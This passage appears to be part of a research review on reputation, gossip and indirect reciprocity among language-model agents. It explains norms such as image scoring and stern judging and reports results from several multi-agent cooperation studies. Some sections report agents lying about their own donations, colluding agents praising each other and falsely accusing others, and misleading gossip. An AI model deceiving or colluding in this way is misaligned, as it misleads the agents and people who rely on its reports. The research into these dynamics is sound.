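Cooperation also requires enough discriminators. If they make up a share x of the population, a bad reputation reduces A's expected benefit by only xqb, because other donors ignore it. With q = 0.5, more than two thirds of the agents must be discriminators. Agents that help everyone don't count towards this share. In Nowak and Sigmund's longer simulations, these agents spread by chance among the discriminators until defectors could invade, and cooperation rose and fell in endless cycles. A marketplace full of agents trained to help everyone could be vulnerable to defectors for the same reason.

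Larger groups make it harder for news to reach enough donors. When about ten players saw each interaction, cooperative strategies made up, on average, 90 per cent of a population of 20, 47 per cent of a population of 50, and 18 per cent of a population of 100. Ten witnesses would be far too few in a marketplace with thousands of agents, unless they passed on what they saw.

### The cost of refusing a defector

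Suppose agent D has a bad reputation because it refused to help someone. A knows this and refuses to help D. Image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so A gets a bad reputation too. C then refuses to help A and also gets a bad reputation, even though A and C were both only following the discriminator's rule of refusing agents with bad reputations. An accident can start the same chain, for example if A tries to help but its connection fails.

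A would have done better to help D. If everyone knows everyone's reputation, a good reputation is worth b = 3 to A on average, and A could have had one by giving up 1 to help D. The same is true for every other agent that meets D. But if they all help D, D loses nothing by having a bad reputation.

*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) gives a general condition for when helping is an agent's best choice. The increase in the agent's chance of a good reputation from helping rather than refusing, multiplied by the long-term value of a good reputation, must exceed c, the payoff the agent gives up by helping. Under image scoring, the increase is the same whether the recipient's reputation is good or bad, so a self-interested agent should either help both kinds of recipient or help neither.

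This makes image scoring fragile, but it doesn't contradict the condition q > c/b, which only compares discriminators with agents that never help. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later theoretical work found that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable once agents sometimes fail to help when they intend to.

### Standing and the leading eight

The remedy is to take the recipient's reputation into account when judging an act. The economist Robert Sugden proposed such a rule in 1986, which Nowak and Sigmund contrast with their own. Everyone starts in good standing and keeps it by helping others in good standing. Refusing to help someone in bad standing doesn't damage one's own standing. Under this rule, A can refuse to help D and remain in good standing, so C helps A and the chain never starts.

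Ohtsuki and Iwasa later searched systematically for norms, meaning rules about which acts earn a good or a bad name, that keep cooperation stable despite errors. They found eight, now known as the leading eight. All eight agree on the following points:

- Helping a good recipient earns a good name, even for an agent that had a bad one.
- Refusing a good recipient earns a bad name.
- A good agent that refuses a bad recipient keeps its good name.

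The eight norms differ on the reputation an agent gets for three actions that are rare when nearly everyone is good: a good agent helping a bad one, a bad agent helping another bad one, and a bad agent refusing to help another bad one. Each action can earn a good or a bad reputation, which gives eight combinations.

Under these norms, A does best by helping good recipients and refusing D. A loses 1 by helping a good recipient but secures a good reputation worth about 3, whereas it would lose 1 by helping D and gain nothing. If A refuses a good recipient by accident, it can repair its reputation by helping the next good recipient it meets.

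However, to judge A's refusal, observers have to know D's reputation at the time as well as what A did. A log of who helped whom is enough for image scoring, but here each entry must also show the recipient's reputation or give enough history to work it out.

### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone holds the same opinion of each agent. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* likens this to a central authority that watches everyone and assigns reputations. If agents form their own opinions from imperfect information, a single disagreement can spread.

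Suppose B thinks D is good, while C has misread a log and thinks D is bad. A also thinks D is bad and refuses to help it. C approves, but B believes A has refused to help a good agent and decides that A is bad. B and C now disagree about A as well as D. If B later refuses to help A, C will think badly of B.

Under stern judging, one of the leading eight norms, good reputations erode when agents form their opinions independently. This norm gives an agent a good reputation for helping good recipients or refusing bad ones, and a bad reputation for doing the opposite. Suppose every agent is a discriminator, which helps recipients it considers good and refuses those it considers bad, and each is good in the eyes of 90 per cent of the others. An observer approves of an agent's act only if the two share the same opinion of the recipient. They do so with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so after one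 more round of judgements only 82 per cent of opinions are good. Further rounds reduce the figure to 70 per cent, then 58, then 51, and it settles at 50.

At that point, reputations are random. Even an agent that always refuses to help looks good to half the observers, because half of them think the agent it refused was bad. Helping no longer improves an agent's reputation, so self-interested agents have no reason to help.

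Image scoring avoids this problem because observers who saw the same act judge it the same way, whatever they think of the recipient. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* finds that the leading eight recover from a single disagreement at different speeds. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* explores another approach, which replaces good and bad with graded scores.

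If a marketplace publishes one reputation for each agent, B and C can't disagree about D's reputation. It may still be wrong, but then everyone makes the same mistake, and D can recover by helping a good agent. Zhu and colleagues point out that classic norms often rely on this kind of central monitoring, which limits their use in decentralised systems.

### How language models judge the same acts

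In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested which norms language models apply. They gave 21 models 43,200 short stories in which one person (the donor) helps or refuses to help another (the recipient). Each story stated whether the recipient had previously seemed good or bad, and the model had to call the donor "good" or "bad". The stories varied in wording, the characters' names and the kind of help needed.

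The researchers then put the norms into a population model. Its 100 members could always help, never help, or help only those with a good name, and they tended to copy strategies that paid well. Everyone adopted the verdicts of the same language model. With public reputations and a benefit five times the cost, four standard norms led to very different rates of cooperation:

| Norm | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient | Predicted cooperation (%) |
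|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | 96 |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good | 75 |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad | 51 |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | 24 |

Nearly all the models approved of helping a good recipient and disapproved of refusing one, but they disagreed about bad recipients. The next table shows how often eleven of the models called the donor good.

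| Model | Refuses a good recipient (%) | Helps a bad recipient (%) | Refuses a bad recipient (%) | Closest norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.4 | 95.6 | 13.5 | Image scoring |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.5 | 99.6 | 62.1 | Between image scoring and simple standing |
| GPT-4o | 19.7 | 99.7 | 68.5 | Simple standing |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.0 | 97.0 | 73.4 | Simple standing |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.5 | 83.8 | 68.4 | Simple standing |
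| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.5 | 62.0 | 69.9 | None |
| Grok 2 | 0.0 | 72.3 | 50.6 | None |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.2 | 26.5 | 82.6 | Stern judging |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 61.4 | 1.3 | Between image scoring and shunning |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.0 | 46.1 | 0.7 | Between image scoring and shunning |
| Llama 2 7B | 84.9 | 100.0 | 83.5 | Nearly everyone is good |

The other ten models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek V3, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 2 13B, and two each from the Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Phi families. All fell between image scoring and simple standing. They almost always approved of helping a bad recipient, and they approved of refusing to help one between 3 and 53 per cent of the time. In most families, newer and larger models were closer to simple standing.

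With public reputations, only Llama 3.3 70B's norm brought cooperation close to its maximum. Grok 2's norm also did well, although it matches no standard norm. GPT-4o's did poorly, which Pires and colleagues attribute to the model sometimes excusing donors who refuse to help recipients with good reputations.

Llama 2 7B's norm produced no cooperation, and the condition from Glynatsi and colleagues explains why. Helping a good recipient raised the chance of being judged good by only 15 percentage points. Even if the benefit of receiving help is five times the cost of giving it, the expected return is only 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 times that cost, which is less than the helper gave up.

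The ranking changed when reputations were private. Cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's norm fell almost to zero, as the calculation for stern judging would suggest. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm produced moderate cooperation in both settings. The population model also covers cases in between, in which members copy one another's opinions. If each member copies once on average, disagreement falls to 37 per cent of its original level.

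These predictions concern populations that accept a language model's verdicts. They don't show whether language-model agents would act on reputations. Testing that would take experiments with populations of agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to give a verdict, mostly when the donor had refused to help, so their figures for those donors rest on fewer stories.

### Groups of three

Many tasks involve more than two agents, so an agent may face good and bad partners at once. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which each of three players can pay 1 into a common pot. The pot grows by a fixed factor, and all three share it equally. If the factor is 2 and two players pay, each player receives 4/3, which leaves the two who paid with a net gain of 1/3 each and the free rider with 4/3.

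Wei and colleagues checked all 262,144 combinations of norm and strategy for this game. The 128 that performed best all follow a principle they call "all good, help; one bad, halt". A player helps if both partners are good, and a good player may refuse to help, without losing its good reputation, if exactly one partner is bad. This second case matters most because free riders are rare at first, so a free rider nearly always has two good partners. If both refuse to help, it gains nothing. Groups with two bad players rarely form, so the rules for them make little difference.

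Between September and December 2025, the researchers asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to approve or disapprove of acts in this game, 50 times for each case. The prompts labelled the acts X and Y to avoid loaded words. When given only the basic facts, both models came close to image scoring. They tended to approve of paying and disapprove of not paying, whatever the partners' reputations.

The researchers then tried two prompts with more background. One described what the leading eight have in common, and the other set the goal of sustaining cooperation and deterring free riders. Both prompts made the models more willing to approve of withholding payment, especially when both partners were bad. When only one partner was bad, the models still approved in only a minority of runs. According to the theory, a population that relied on the models' judgments would be vulnerable to free riders.

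Wei and colleagues did not simulate such a population, so this prediction is less direct than those of Pires and colleagues. Wei and colleagues' results still cast doubt on whether newer models will keep moving towards simple standing, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are newer than any of the 21 models in the earlier study. But the game and the wording also differed between the studies, and either could explain the change.

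Twelve of the 128 combinations can also get stuck in a state where almost everyone has a bad reputation. This happens when players with bad reputations have few ways to recover and observers wrongly assign bad reputations much more often than good ones. A marketplace's reputation system should therefore give agents with bad ratings a realistic way to earn back good ones.

### Would a shared model give agents a shared norm?

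Thousands of agents may run on the same language model, which might seem to solve the problem of private opinions. The argument goes as follows:

1. Agents that run on the same model apply the same norm.
2. Agents that apply the same norm form the same opinion of each agent.
3. If opinions agree, a norm such as stern judging works as well as it does with public reputations.
4. The model's norm is one that sustains cooperation when opinions agree.
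5. A population of agents on one model can therefore sustain cooperation without public reputations.

A model doesn't always apply the same norm. In the study by Pires and colleagues, the 21 models were on average almost 40 per cent less likely to judge a donor good for refusing to help a recipient with a bad reputation when the story specified a concrete need and the cost of helping than when it was vague. Changing the gender or apparent region of the names shifted verdicts by almost 10 per cent at most. Some models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Small, were much more consistent than others.

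A model's judgements also depend on its instructions, and two operators may instruct the same model differently. Telling Gemini 1.5 Pro that the goal was to maximise cooperation cut its approval of refusing to help a recipient with a bad reputation from 69.9 to 44.3 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B's approval of helping a recipient with a good reputation fell from 84.7 to 1.8 per cent when the prompt asked it to consider what would happen if everyone judged as it did.

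The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that agents who share a norm will also share opinions. Two agents with the same norm will still disagree about A if one has seen a different log or misread an entry. In the population model, cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's norm almost disappears when reputations are private, even though everyone uses that norm.

A suitable norm works well once opinions agree, but few of the models had one. Of the 21 models, only Llama 3.3 70B came close to the norm with the highest predicted cooperation, and in groups of three, the verdicts of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short of a suitable norm. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may judge differently.

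A shared model can still help, because agents that use it will usually reach the same verdict if they also read the same record under the same instructions. Agents on different models may disagree even with the same record and instructions. Suppose a public log shows that A helped a known defector. On the figures above, an agent on Claude 3.5 Haiku would call A good 95.6 per cent of the time, and one on Llama 3.3 70B only 26.5 per cent. If their verdicts were independent, they would disagree about A 71 per cent of the time. A marketplace with a mix of models should therefore publish each agent's reputation, calculated by one stated rule, along with the acts behind it.

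## Experiments with reputation and gossip among language-model agents

A model can call a donor good or bad without giving anything up, but acting on that judgment means giving something up for agents with a good reputation and withholding it from the rest. Three groups of researchers have built populations of language-model agents to see whether they do this. Vallinder and Hughes gave donors an accurate record of recent donations. Zhu and colleagues replaced the record with public messages that may be false. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, also let agents choose and drop their partners.

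### Strategies passed down through generations

In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, twelve agents start with 10 units each. They alternate between donor and recipient, with a new partner in every round. Recipients get twice what donors give up, so c/b is one half. After twelve rounds, the average agent would have 30,720 units if donors always gave everything, and 10 if they never gave anything.

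Before the first round, each agent writes a one-sentence strategy, which then appears in its prompt whenever it is the donor. After the twelfth round, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents receive the survivors' strategies and scores, with instructions to modify this advice into their own strategies, and the game starts again. This continues for ten generations. The model never changes, so anything the population learns is in the text of the strategies.

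A donor sees how many units the recipient has and a short trail of past donations. In one round 4 prompt, the recipient had given away 60 per cent of its units in round 3. The agent that received them had given 50 per cent in round 2, and that agent's recipient had given 50 per cent in round 1. The older entries let a donor judge the latest donation by who received it, as the standing rule requires. The agents don't know how many rounds there will be, so they can't plan to defect in the last one.

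Vallinder and Hughes ran five populations on each of three models from 2024. On average, only the Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations grew more cooperative. All five GPT-4o populations started poor and got slightly poorer over the generations. Several Gemini 1.5 Flash populations improved for a while and then fell sharply.

The outcome also depended heavily on the first strategies an agent population wrote. In the three Claude populations that became cooperative, the first generation gave 50, 53 and 54 per cent on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population ends in mutual defection if its early generosity falls below some threshold. That is plausible, but five runs are weak evidence. Even if early generosity made no difference, there would be a one-in-ten chance that the two least generous populations were the two that failed.

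The published strategies suggest how generosity came to benefit the donor. One Claude agent in the first generation gave 40 per cent at first and after that the average of the three donations in the trail. Suppose everyone follows this rule and agent A gives away one extra unit. A's donation is one of the three that its next donor averages. If that donor has as many units as A, it gives about a third of a unit more, and A receives twice that, or 0.67, which is less than the unit A gave away.

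A Claude strategy from the tenth generation started by donating 62 per cent and put 76 per cent of the weight on the recipient's own last donation. Under this rule A gets back about 2 × 0.76 = 1.52 for its extra unit, at least until donations reach the strategy's cap of 89 per cent. The break-even weight is again c/b, or one half. Two other Claude strategies from the tenth generation put weights of 85 and 90 per cent on the recipient's last donation, whereas their first-generation counterparts had weighted all three equally. GPT-4o's strategies became more cautious. One from the first generation opened by donating 20 per cent, and one from the tenth opened with 6 per cent.

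It is unclear how much of the change came from selection. Generous agents were more likely to survive in six generations of the most successful Claude population and in two generations of the most successful GPT-4o population. But new Claude agents often gave more than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents gave less. This drift could raise or lower donations even if generosity had no effect on survival. Separating selection from drift would require comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed population, which Vallinder and Hughes leave to future work.

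The researchers varied how much donors could see. When donors saw only the recipient's last donation, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and not at all among Gemini agents. The researchers report no runs in which donors saw nothing, so the experiment doesn't show how much the Claude agents would have given to recipients they knew nothing about.

In another version, donors could punish a recipient by spending some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. The Claude populations ended up richer on average, although their agents punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14.29 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer.

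Zhu and colleagues later objected that these results depend on favourable initial conditions and cover few models. They also pointed out that cooperation is not an equilibrium in a game with a fixed number of rounds, but this objection is weaker because the agents didn't know which round was the last. The small number of models is a more serious concern. In Zhu and colleagues' own experiments, the smaller GPT-4o Mini gave nearly every time, so GPT-4o's poor results are weak evidence about OpenAI's models in general.

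### One round of public gossip

Zhu and colleagues call their system ALIGN, short for Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network. Nine agents play a donation game in which the donor can give up 1 so that the recipient gets 5. Each pair meets once, for 36 meetings in total, and each agent is the donor four times and the recipient four times. The prompt describes every agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational.

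Suppose John is the donor and Kate the recipient. John's prompt contains the rules, the resources each of them holds, his memory of his own past rounds, every public message so far, and a warning that Kate will publish a message about his choice. John writes a short justification and decides to cooperate, so he loses 1 unit of resources and Kate gains 5.

Kate then picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a message of up to 150 words, again with a justification. In one round, on DeepSeek-V3.1 in its thinking mode, Kate's message praised John's generosity and expressed hope that it would set an example. The message stays in the public log permanently. The next time John takes part, he is the recipient, and his donor, who has never met him, can read Kate's message before deciding whether to help.

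In the comparison runs, agents had the same instructions and memory, but recipients published nothing. Zhu and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, with five runs of each. The table lists the four they class as chat models first, then the four they class as reasoning models. Each figure is the percentage of donors that cooperated.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, last round known | Gossip, future heavily discounted |
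|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 96 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (non-thinking) | 0 | 94 | 0 | 27 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 | 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (thinking) | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 73 | 0 | 52 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 69 | 0 | 4 |

Gossip raised cooperation in every model. Direct reciprocity can't explain the increase, because no pair met twice. The averages for Qwen3 and Gemini have standard errors of 24 and 22 points, so the ranking among the less cooperative models is uncertain.

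The prompt might explain part of the increase. In the gossip runs it included a notice to donors that a permanent public message would follow, and people often behave better when they know others are watching. Another set of runs tested this by letting recipients publish only a 0 or a 1, with no agreed meaning. The messages were just as public, but o4-mini's cooperation fell from 98 to 20 per cent, LLaMA's from 94 to 10 and Kimi's from 73 to 3. Publicity alone was clearly not enough to sustain cooperation in these models, though GPT-4o Mini stayed at 99 per cent and DeepSeek in thinking mode still cooperated 82 per cent of the time.

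When the researchers told all agents that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning, four of the models cooperated 99 per cent of the time or more, at least as often as with written messages. The other four cooperated less than with written messages, and Qwen3 reached only 36 per cent. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a binary signal can't fully replace language. That holds for the weaker models here, though the gaps for Gemini and Qwen3 are within the uncertainty of their averages. A rating with an agreed meaning was enough for DeepSeek and o4-mini.

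Results also varied with the form of the game. In a five-agent version, both partners chose simultaneously whether to help, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Even with gossip, LLaMA cooperated only 17 per cent of the time and Gemini 23 per cent. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 91 per cent of the time without gossip.

### A defector joins the group

High cooperation among agents that all run on one model doesn't show that they would refuse to help a defector. To test whether they would, Zhu and colleagues added a greedy agent that never helped or posted messages. The others helped it less and less as reports of its behaviour built up. Each agent could meet it only once, so a donor's reason for refusing must have come from other agents' messages.

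One agent, Luke, published a harsh criticism of the greedy agent, with the justification that criticism would deter later defections. Reasoning models criticised the greedy agent more strongly than chat models did. Donors can avoid a defector only if recipients report it, yet in the five-agent game only about 40 per cent of the models' messages about defections had a negative tone.

### When the future counts for little

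In the main runs, Zhu and colleagues told the agents that the game would continue indefinitely but stopped it after 36 meetings. They also gave the agents a discount factor, γ, of 0.99, so a payoff one round later counts for 99 per cent as much. The discount factor affects incentives in the same way as the continuation probability w.

Suppose all agents help anyone with a clean record and never help an agent that has defected. An agent that keeps helping pays 1, receives 5 in the next round, pays 1 in the one after, and so on. The total is worth

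−1 + 5γ − γ² + 5γ³ − … = (5γ − 1)/(1 − γ²)

An agent that refuses gets nothing now or later, so helping is worthwhile if γ is at least c/b = 1/5. With γ = 0.5, helping yields a total of 2, and DeepSeek in thinking mode arrived at about the same figure in its written justification. With γ = 0.1, helping yields −0.51, so refusing is better.

In the runs with γ = 0.1 (last column of the table), DeepSeek in thinking mode, o4-mini and Qwen3 almost stopped cooperating, although the gossip continued as before. With γ = 0.5, DeepSeek cooperated 80 per cent of the time and o4-mini 97 per cent. These two models gave when the benefit of a good reputation outweighed what they gave up and refused when it didn't, which is good evidence of reputation-based reciprocity.

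Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning models follow incentives doesn't fit all four reasoning models, since Kimi still cooperated 52 per cent of the time when the discount factor γ was 0.1. GPT-4o Mini cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time at all three discount factors. LLaMA's behaviour made little sense, since it cooperated 24 per cent of the time with γ = 0.1 but 1 per cent with γ = 0.5.

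The prompt also advised the agents to imagine deviating from their plan for a single step and check whether that would raise their total payoff. With γ = 0.99, removing this advice left DeepSeek in thinking mode and o4-mini at 100 per cent, while Kimi fell from 73 to 46 and Gemini rose from 60 to 91. The researchers report no such comparison for γ = 0.1, so it is uncertain whether the reasoning models would have stopped cooperating there without the advice.

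### Sellers, buyers and reviews

Zhu and colleagues built a market with six sellers and six buyers because the donation game has no products whose quality a buyer must take on trust. A seller makes a high-quality or low-quality product, and the high-quality one costs 1 more to make. The buyer orders a custom version for 3 or a standard one for 1, or buys nothing. The table gives the seller's payoff first, then the buyer's.

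| | Custom order | Standard order |
|---|---|---|
| **High quality** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low quality** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the buyer orders, the seller earns 1 more by cutting quality. If the chance of high quality is p, a custom order is worth 3p to the buyer and a standard order is worth 1 + p, so a custom order is better for the buyer only if p is above one half. Without reviews, self-interested sellers make low-quality products, buyers order the standard version, and each side gets 1. Reviews can make it worthwhile to supply high quality, because a seller with a bad reputation loses custom orders.

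| Model | High quality without reviews (%) | With reviews (%) | Custom orders without reviews (%) | With reviews (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (non-thinking) | 17 | 71 | 19 | 46 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0 | 80 | 1 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 35 | 19 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (thinking) | 11 | 99 | 8 | 95 |
| o4-mini | 82 | 83 | 27 | 72 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 26 | 99 | 15 | 38 |
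| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 20 | 67 | 1 | 62 |

Only DeepSeek in thinking mode came close to the best outcome. Kimi's sellers cooperated just as reliably, but its buyers didn't trust them. With reviews, the buyers placed custom orders only 38 per cent of the time, although 99 per cent of the products were good. The sellers paid for quality and got little in return, so their average payoff fell from 1.05 to 0.76.

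GPT-4o Mini had the oddest results. It gave almost every time in the donation game but made poor products 87 per cent of the time, even with reviews. Its generosity apparently depends on the task looking like a choice about helping someone. Operators who plan to use agents as sellers should therefore test them as sellers, because results from a donation game could be very misleading.

### Choosing and dropping partners

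Agents in the experiments above could not choose their partners. In most marketplaces they could, and an agent that can leave a bad partner has less need to punish it.

In a prisoner's dilemma where exploiting a cooperator earns 5, mutual cooperation earns 3 and mutual defection earns 1, two cooperators who stay together earn 3 each per round. A defector earns 5 once, and then its partner leaves. If it spends m rounds among other defectors, earning 1 each time, before it finds another cooperator to exploit, its average payoff is (5 + m)/(1 + m). This is below 3 if m is greater than 1, so defection earns less than cooperation when it takes more than one round to find each new victim. In a large market full of strangers, a defector may find a new victim immediately, unless potential partners already know its reputation.

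Ren and colleagues combined partner choice with reputation in a system called RepuNet. Their populations had 20 agents, most of them running on GPT-4o Mini, a 2024 model. The researchers described ten agents as self-interested and ten as altruistic. The agents started with no links. A link from A to B meant A was willing to deal with B again.

After an encounter with agent B, agent A writes a short description of B's reputation and scores it from −1 to 1. If A already has an opinion of B, it revises that opinion based on the encounter. A also updates a description of its own reputation. It then decides whether to form a link to B, or to keep or cut an existing one.

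A may also gossip about B to another agent in its network, C. C summarises what A said and rates its credibility on a five-point scale, taking into account A's reputation with C and how much of the gossip C heard earlier seemed unreliable. C then revises its opinion of B and can cut its link to B if it has one. C can't form a new link to an agent it has never met.

Ren and colleagues tried this in three settings. The first was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. In the second, residents decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme. In the third, an investor gave money to a trustee, the money doubled, and the trustee kept or broke its promise about how to divide it. The table shows the percentage of agents that cooperated, joined the programme or completed an investment successfully, averaged over the last five rounds of five runs.

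| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93 | 85 | 98 |
| Without gossip | 90 | 81 | 96 |
| Without reputation | 46 | 29 | 26 |
| Without either | 9 | 19 | 17 |

If all agents played the prisoner's dilemma equally often, the overall cooperation rates limit how much each of the two groups can have cooperated. When the overall rate was 9 per cent, the altruists can't have cooperated more than 18 per cent of the time, so telling an agent to be altruistic had little lasting effect. When it was 93 per cent, the self-interested agents must have cooperated at least 86 per cent of the time. But isolated defectors may have played less often, in which case the agents changed less than these figures suggest.

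Removing gossip made almost no difference, probably for two reasons. In a group of 20, agents can learn about many of the others directly. Also, about 90 per cent of the gossip was positive, and a listener can't use praise to form a link with a stranger, so it couldn't act on most of the messages. Gossip did seem to help in the prisoner's dilemma when agents kept no reputations. Cooperation there was 46 per cent with gossip and 9 per cent without it, but results in that condition varied widely between runs.

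Snapshots of the networks show cooperators in dense clusters, with low-scoring agents at the edges or cut off. Partner choice could naturally explain the high cooperation, but Ren and colleagues ran no version in which agents kept reputations without being able to cut links. The threat of losing partners may have led agents to cooperate, or written reputations may have changed how they treated the partners they had.

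Two other models gave similar results in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation rose from 10 to 95 per cent with Qwen3 Plus and from 25 to 95 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But all these populations included altruists, so the clusters could form around them. Zhu and colleagues criticise the design for this reason. They gave all their own agents the same self-interested instructions.

### Who gains from false gossip

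In ALIGN, a recipient can't gain much from lying about its partner after they meet, because the partner has already made its choice and the two won't meet again. Zhu and colleagues' proof that gossip can sustain cooperation depends on this. Honest reporting is stable in their model because the recipient gains nothing by lying, but it gains nothing from honesty either, so even a small incentive to lie could change its report.

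Several kinds of agent would have a reason to spread misleading gossip. A donor that defected benefits if others believe it helped. Two partners can praise each other regardless of how they behave. A seller gains customers if buyers believe that a rival's products are bad. An agent with a bad reputation can also mislead without saying anything false, by reporting that a donor refused to help it and leaving out the reason.

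Random mistakes do less damage than one might expect. Suppose a fraction e of reports are the wrong way round, and donors act on the latest report about each recipient. Helping then earns John a good report with probability 1 − e, and refusing earns him one with probability e. The difference, 1 − 2e, decides whether his next donor gives him 5, so helping pays if

0.99 × 5 × (1 − 2e) ≥ 1

This holds until about 40 per cent of reports are wrong. With b = 3, c = 1 and no discounting, the limit is one third. Deliberate lies can do more harm because the liar chooses whom to help and whom to hurt.

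Some unplanned false reports appeared in ALIGN. An agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite thanked Jack for cooperating when he had just defected. Another, on Qwen3, condemned Jack for defecting when he had cooperated, and urged others to refuse him. Neither agent had anything obvious to gain, so these may well have been errors in reading the prompt, though a mistaken accusation damages Jack's reputation as much as a deliberate one.

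Zhu and colleagues tested deliberate lies by adding two colluders that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders. This is encouraging, but two colluders among honest agents are a fairly mild attack. A larger group could fill the log with praise for its own members.

In another test, donors could publish a report on their own behaviour alongside the recipient's.

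| Model | Cooperation with recipients' reports only (%) | Cooperation with donors' reports as well (%) | Honest donor reports (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 99 | 92 | 91 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (non-thinking) | 94 | 73 | 88 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94 | 15 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60 | 71 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (thinking) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 98 | 94 | 97 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73 | 22 | 49 |
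| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69 | 0 | 36 |

Most models still cooperated when agents could lie, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign of robustness. But cooperation nearly disappeared among LLaMA agents and ended among Qwen3 agents. LLaMA's cooperation and honesty rates are identical, as they would be if its donors always claimed to have cooperated. One Qwen3 donor reasoned that its recipient would report the defection truthfully, but that other agents might not know which of the two to believe.

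Lying didn't raise earnings in these populations. LLaMA agents earned 1.88 per round when only recipients reported and 0.29 when donors could report too. However, every agent in a run used the same model, so liars mostly dealt with other liars, and the test doesn't show what a single dishonest donor would earn among honest ones.

The other two experiments provide no evidence on lying. Donors in Vallinder and Hughes' experiment always saw accurate records. Ren and colleagues' agents rated the credibility of gossip, but the researchers never planted false gossip to see whether agents would rate it as less credible. The ratings could even help colluders, because agents with good reputations are considered more credible, and colluders can give one another good reputations.

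An agent that never meets the same partner twice can still check some of what it reads. It knows how it behaved, so it can recognise a false accusation against itself and stop believing the accuser. False praise is harder to detect. If B falsely praises D to A, A finds out only when D refuses to help, and by then the refusal has already harmed A.

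## Repeated partners and reputation compared on the same models

Most experiments on repeated play and on reputation used different models, games and prompts, so their cooperation rates can't show which arrangement works better. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both on the same six models and games. It also tested mediators and contracts, which can make cooperation worthwhile even between agents that meet only once.

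### Six models and five games

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points and gave the options neutral labels. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in five games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns 2 each and mutual defection 1 each. A defector facing a cooperator earns 3, and the cooperator gets 0. This is the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, plus one point for everybody.
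- In the public goods game, each of three players keeps a point or pays it into a pot, which grows by half before all three share it.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers choose prices from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus 2. Undercutting a partner at 5 therefore earns 6, and the same reasoning drives both down to 2.
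- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money and a trustee decides whether to share the proceeds. Each gets 10 if both cooperate, but the trustee gets 20 if it keeps everything.
- In the stag hunt, cooperating is the best choice whenever the partner cooperates, so there is no temptation to exploit anyone.

Agents keep the same partners under repetition, while under reputation they get new partners each round and see what those partners did before. One version of the reputation setup shows only the partner's own record, and the other adds the records of the partner's former partners, their former partners, and so on. In all versions, agents see the last three rounds, and there is an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one.

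The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The averages leave out the stag hunt.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
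| Reputation, former partners' records too | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
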